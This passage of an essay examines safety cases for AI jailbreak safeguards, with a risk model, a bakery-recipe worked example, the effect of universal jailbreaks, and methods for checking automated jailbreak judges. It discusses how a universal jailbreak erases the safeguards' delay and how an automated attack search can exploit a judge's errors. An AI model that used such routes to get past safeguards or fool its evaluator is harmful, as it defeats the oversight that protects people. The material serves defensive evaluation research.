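1. The model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular path to harm.
2. The requests in the test represent what those novices would ask.
3. The testers are at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as the novices.
4. A mathematical model turns the testers' effort into an estimate of harm that is not too low.
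5. If the estimate approaches the acceptable limit, the developer corrects the problem within a month, and the risk can't cross the limit sooner.
6. The safeguards stay in place.
7. Therefore the model does not raise the risk above the limit.

For the fourth premise, let $a$ be the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time people are willing to invest, and $p(t)$ their chance of success after time $t$. The expected damage per year is

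$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

and the model's contribution is the difference between $R$ with the guarded model and $R$ with no model at all. Safeguards delay the attacker's progress. If someone makes $Q$ requests a day and needs an extra time $E(r)$ to get $r$ of them past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

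Suppose 50 rivals a year try to copy the bakery's house loaf. A rival with 300 answers from a chatbot has a 10% chance of success, and an unguarded chatbot gives ten answers a day, so this takes 30 days. If 40% of rivals will spend that long, the bakery can expect $50 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 2$ copies a year. If getting past the safeguards adds 90 days, and only 5% of rivals will spend 120 days, the expected number falls to 0.25. Without any chatbot, reaching the same 10% chance takes 200 days, only 1% of rivals will spend that long, and the expected number is 0.05. The guarded chatbot therefore adds 0.2 copies a year, compared with 1.95 for an unguarded one.

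This result depends on the 300 answers taking 90 days, which assumes that the rival has to keep working to get them through. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work. If the rival finds one in seven hours, as the institute's testers did at the end of its trend, the 300 answers take little more than 30 days and the expected number of copies returns to almost 2. The time needed to find the first universal jailbreak can therefore rise steeply without lowering the risk much. A novice might also be able to afford the leaderboard's $14,200, since Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

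The fifth premise is meant to deal with a sudden universal jailbreak. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices needed a long time to finish their projects. A developer who reacted within a month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues concede that this doesn't work for harms that someone could cause within days or with only a few requests.

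I would expect most disputes to concern the third and fourth premises.

Even if the testers are more skilled than a typical novice, a novice can get a jailbreak from someone more skilled than the testers. The mathematical model also treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed, whereas a published jailbreak would help every attacker at once and might attract new ones. Its inputs come largely from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious values. If the values are too cautious, the estimates will raise false alarms.

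### Checking the judge

All these results, including the time that a safety case attributes to the safeguards, depend on a judge that decides which replies gave real help. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic warns that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Ryan's summary in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advises developers to compare automated judges with human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the test settings so that others can repeat the test. It also advises them to measure wrongful refusals and test long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

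This advice comes from one company's experience, and it covers safety tests in general more than tests against determined attackers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much of the testing takes place inside the companies that develop the models, so outsiders can't easily check whether companies follow the advice.

The first check on a jailbreak judge is to have people label a sample of replies from the experiment itself without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include replies that the judge called harmless, or the check can't find harmful replies that the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 replies, and people confirm that 160 of them are harmful. They then read 300 of the 9,800 unflagged replies and find nothing harmful. By the $3/n$ rule, up to 1% of the unflagged replies, or 98, could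 still be harmful. The judge's precision is about 80%, but its recall could be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

Evaluators should publish both figures for each model and type of attack, along with the number of labels used to calculate them. Readers can then correct the reported attack success rate (ASR), as Gao recommends. An average over all models can hide low precision on one of them. In FAR.AI's random sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, the automated system flagged two, and reviewers found both harmless, so its precision in that sample was zero.

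Evaluators should also test the judge itself on harmful replies in varied styles and framings, harmless replies that sound dangerous, and confident answers with invented facts. They should mix a few replies with known labels into every batch.

If an automated search used one judge's scores to find attacks, a different judge should count the successes. Suppose the attack success rate rises from 20% to 80% according to the first judge, but only from 20% to 30% according to the second. The search may have exploited the first judge's errors, or the second judge may be missing real harm. People can find out by labelling the replies where the judges disagree. The second judge should come from a different model family, and testers shouldn't use its verdicts to choose between attacks.
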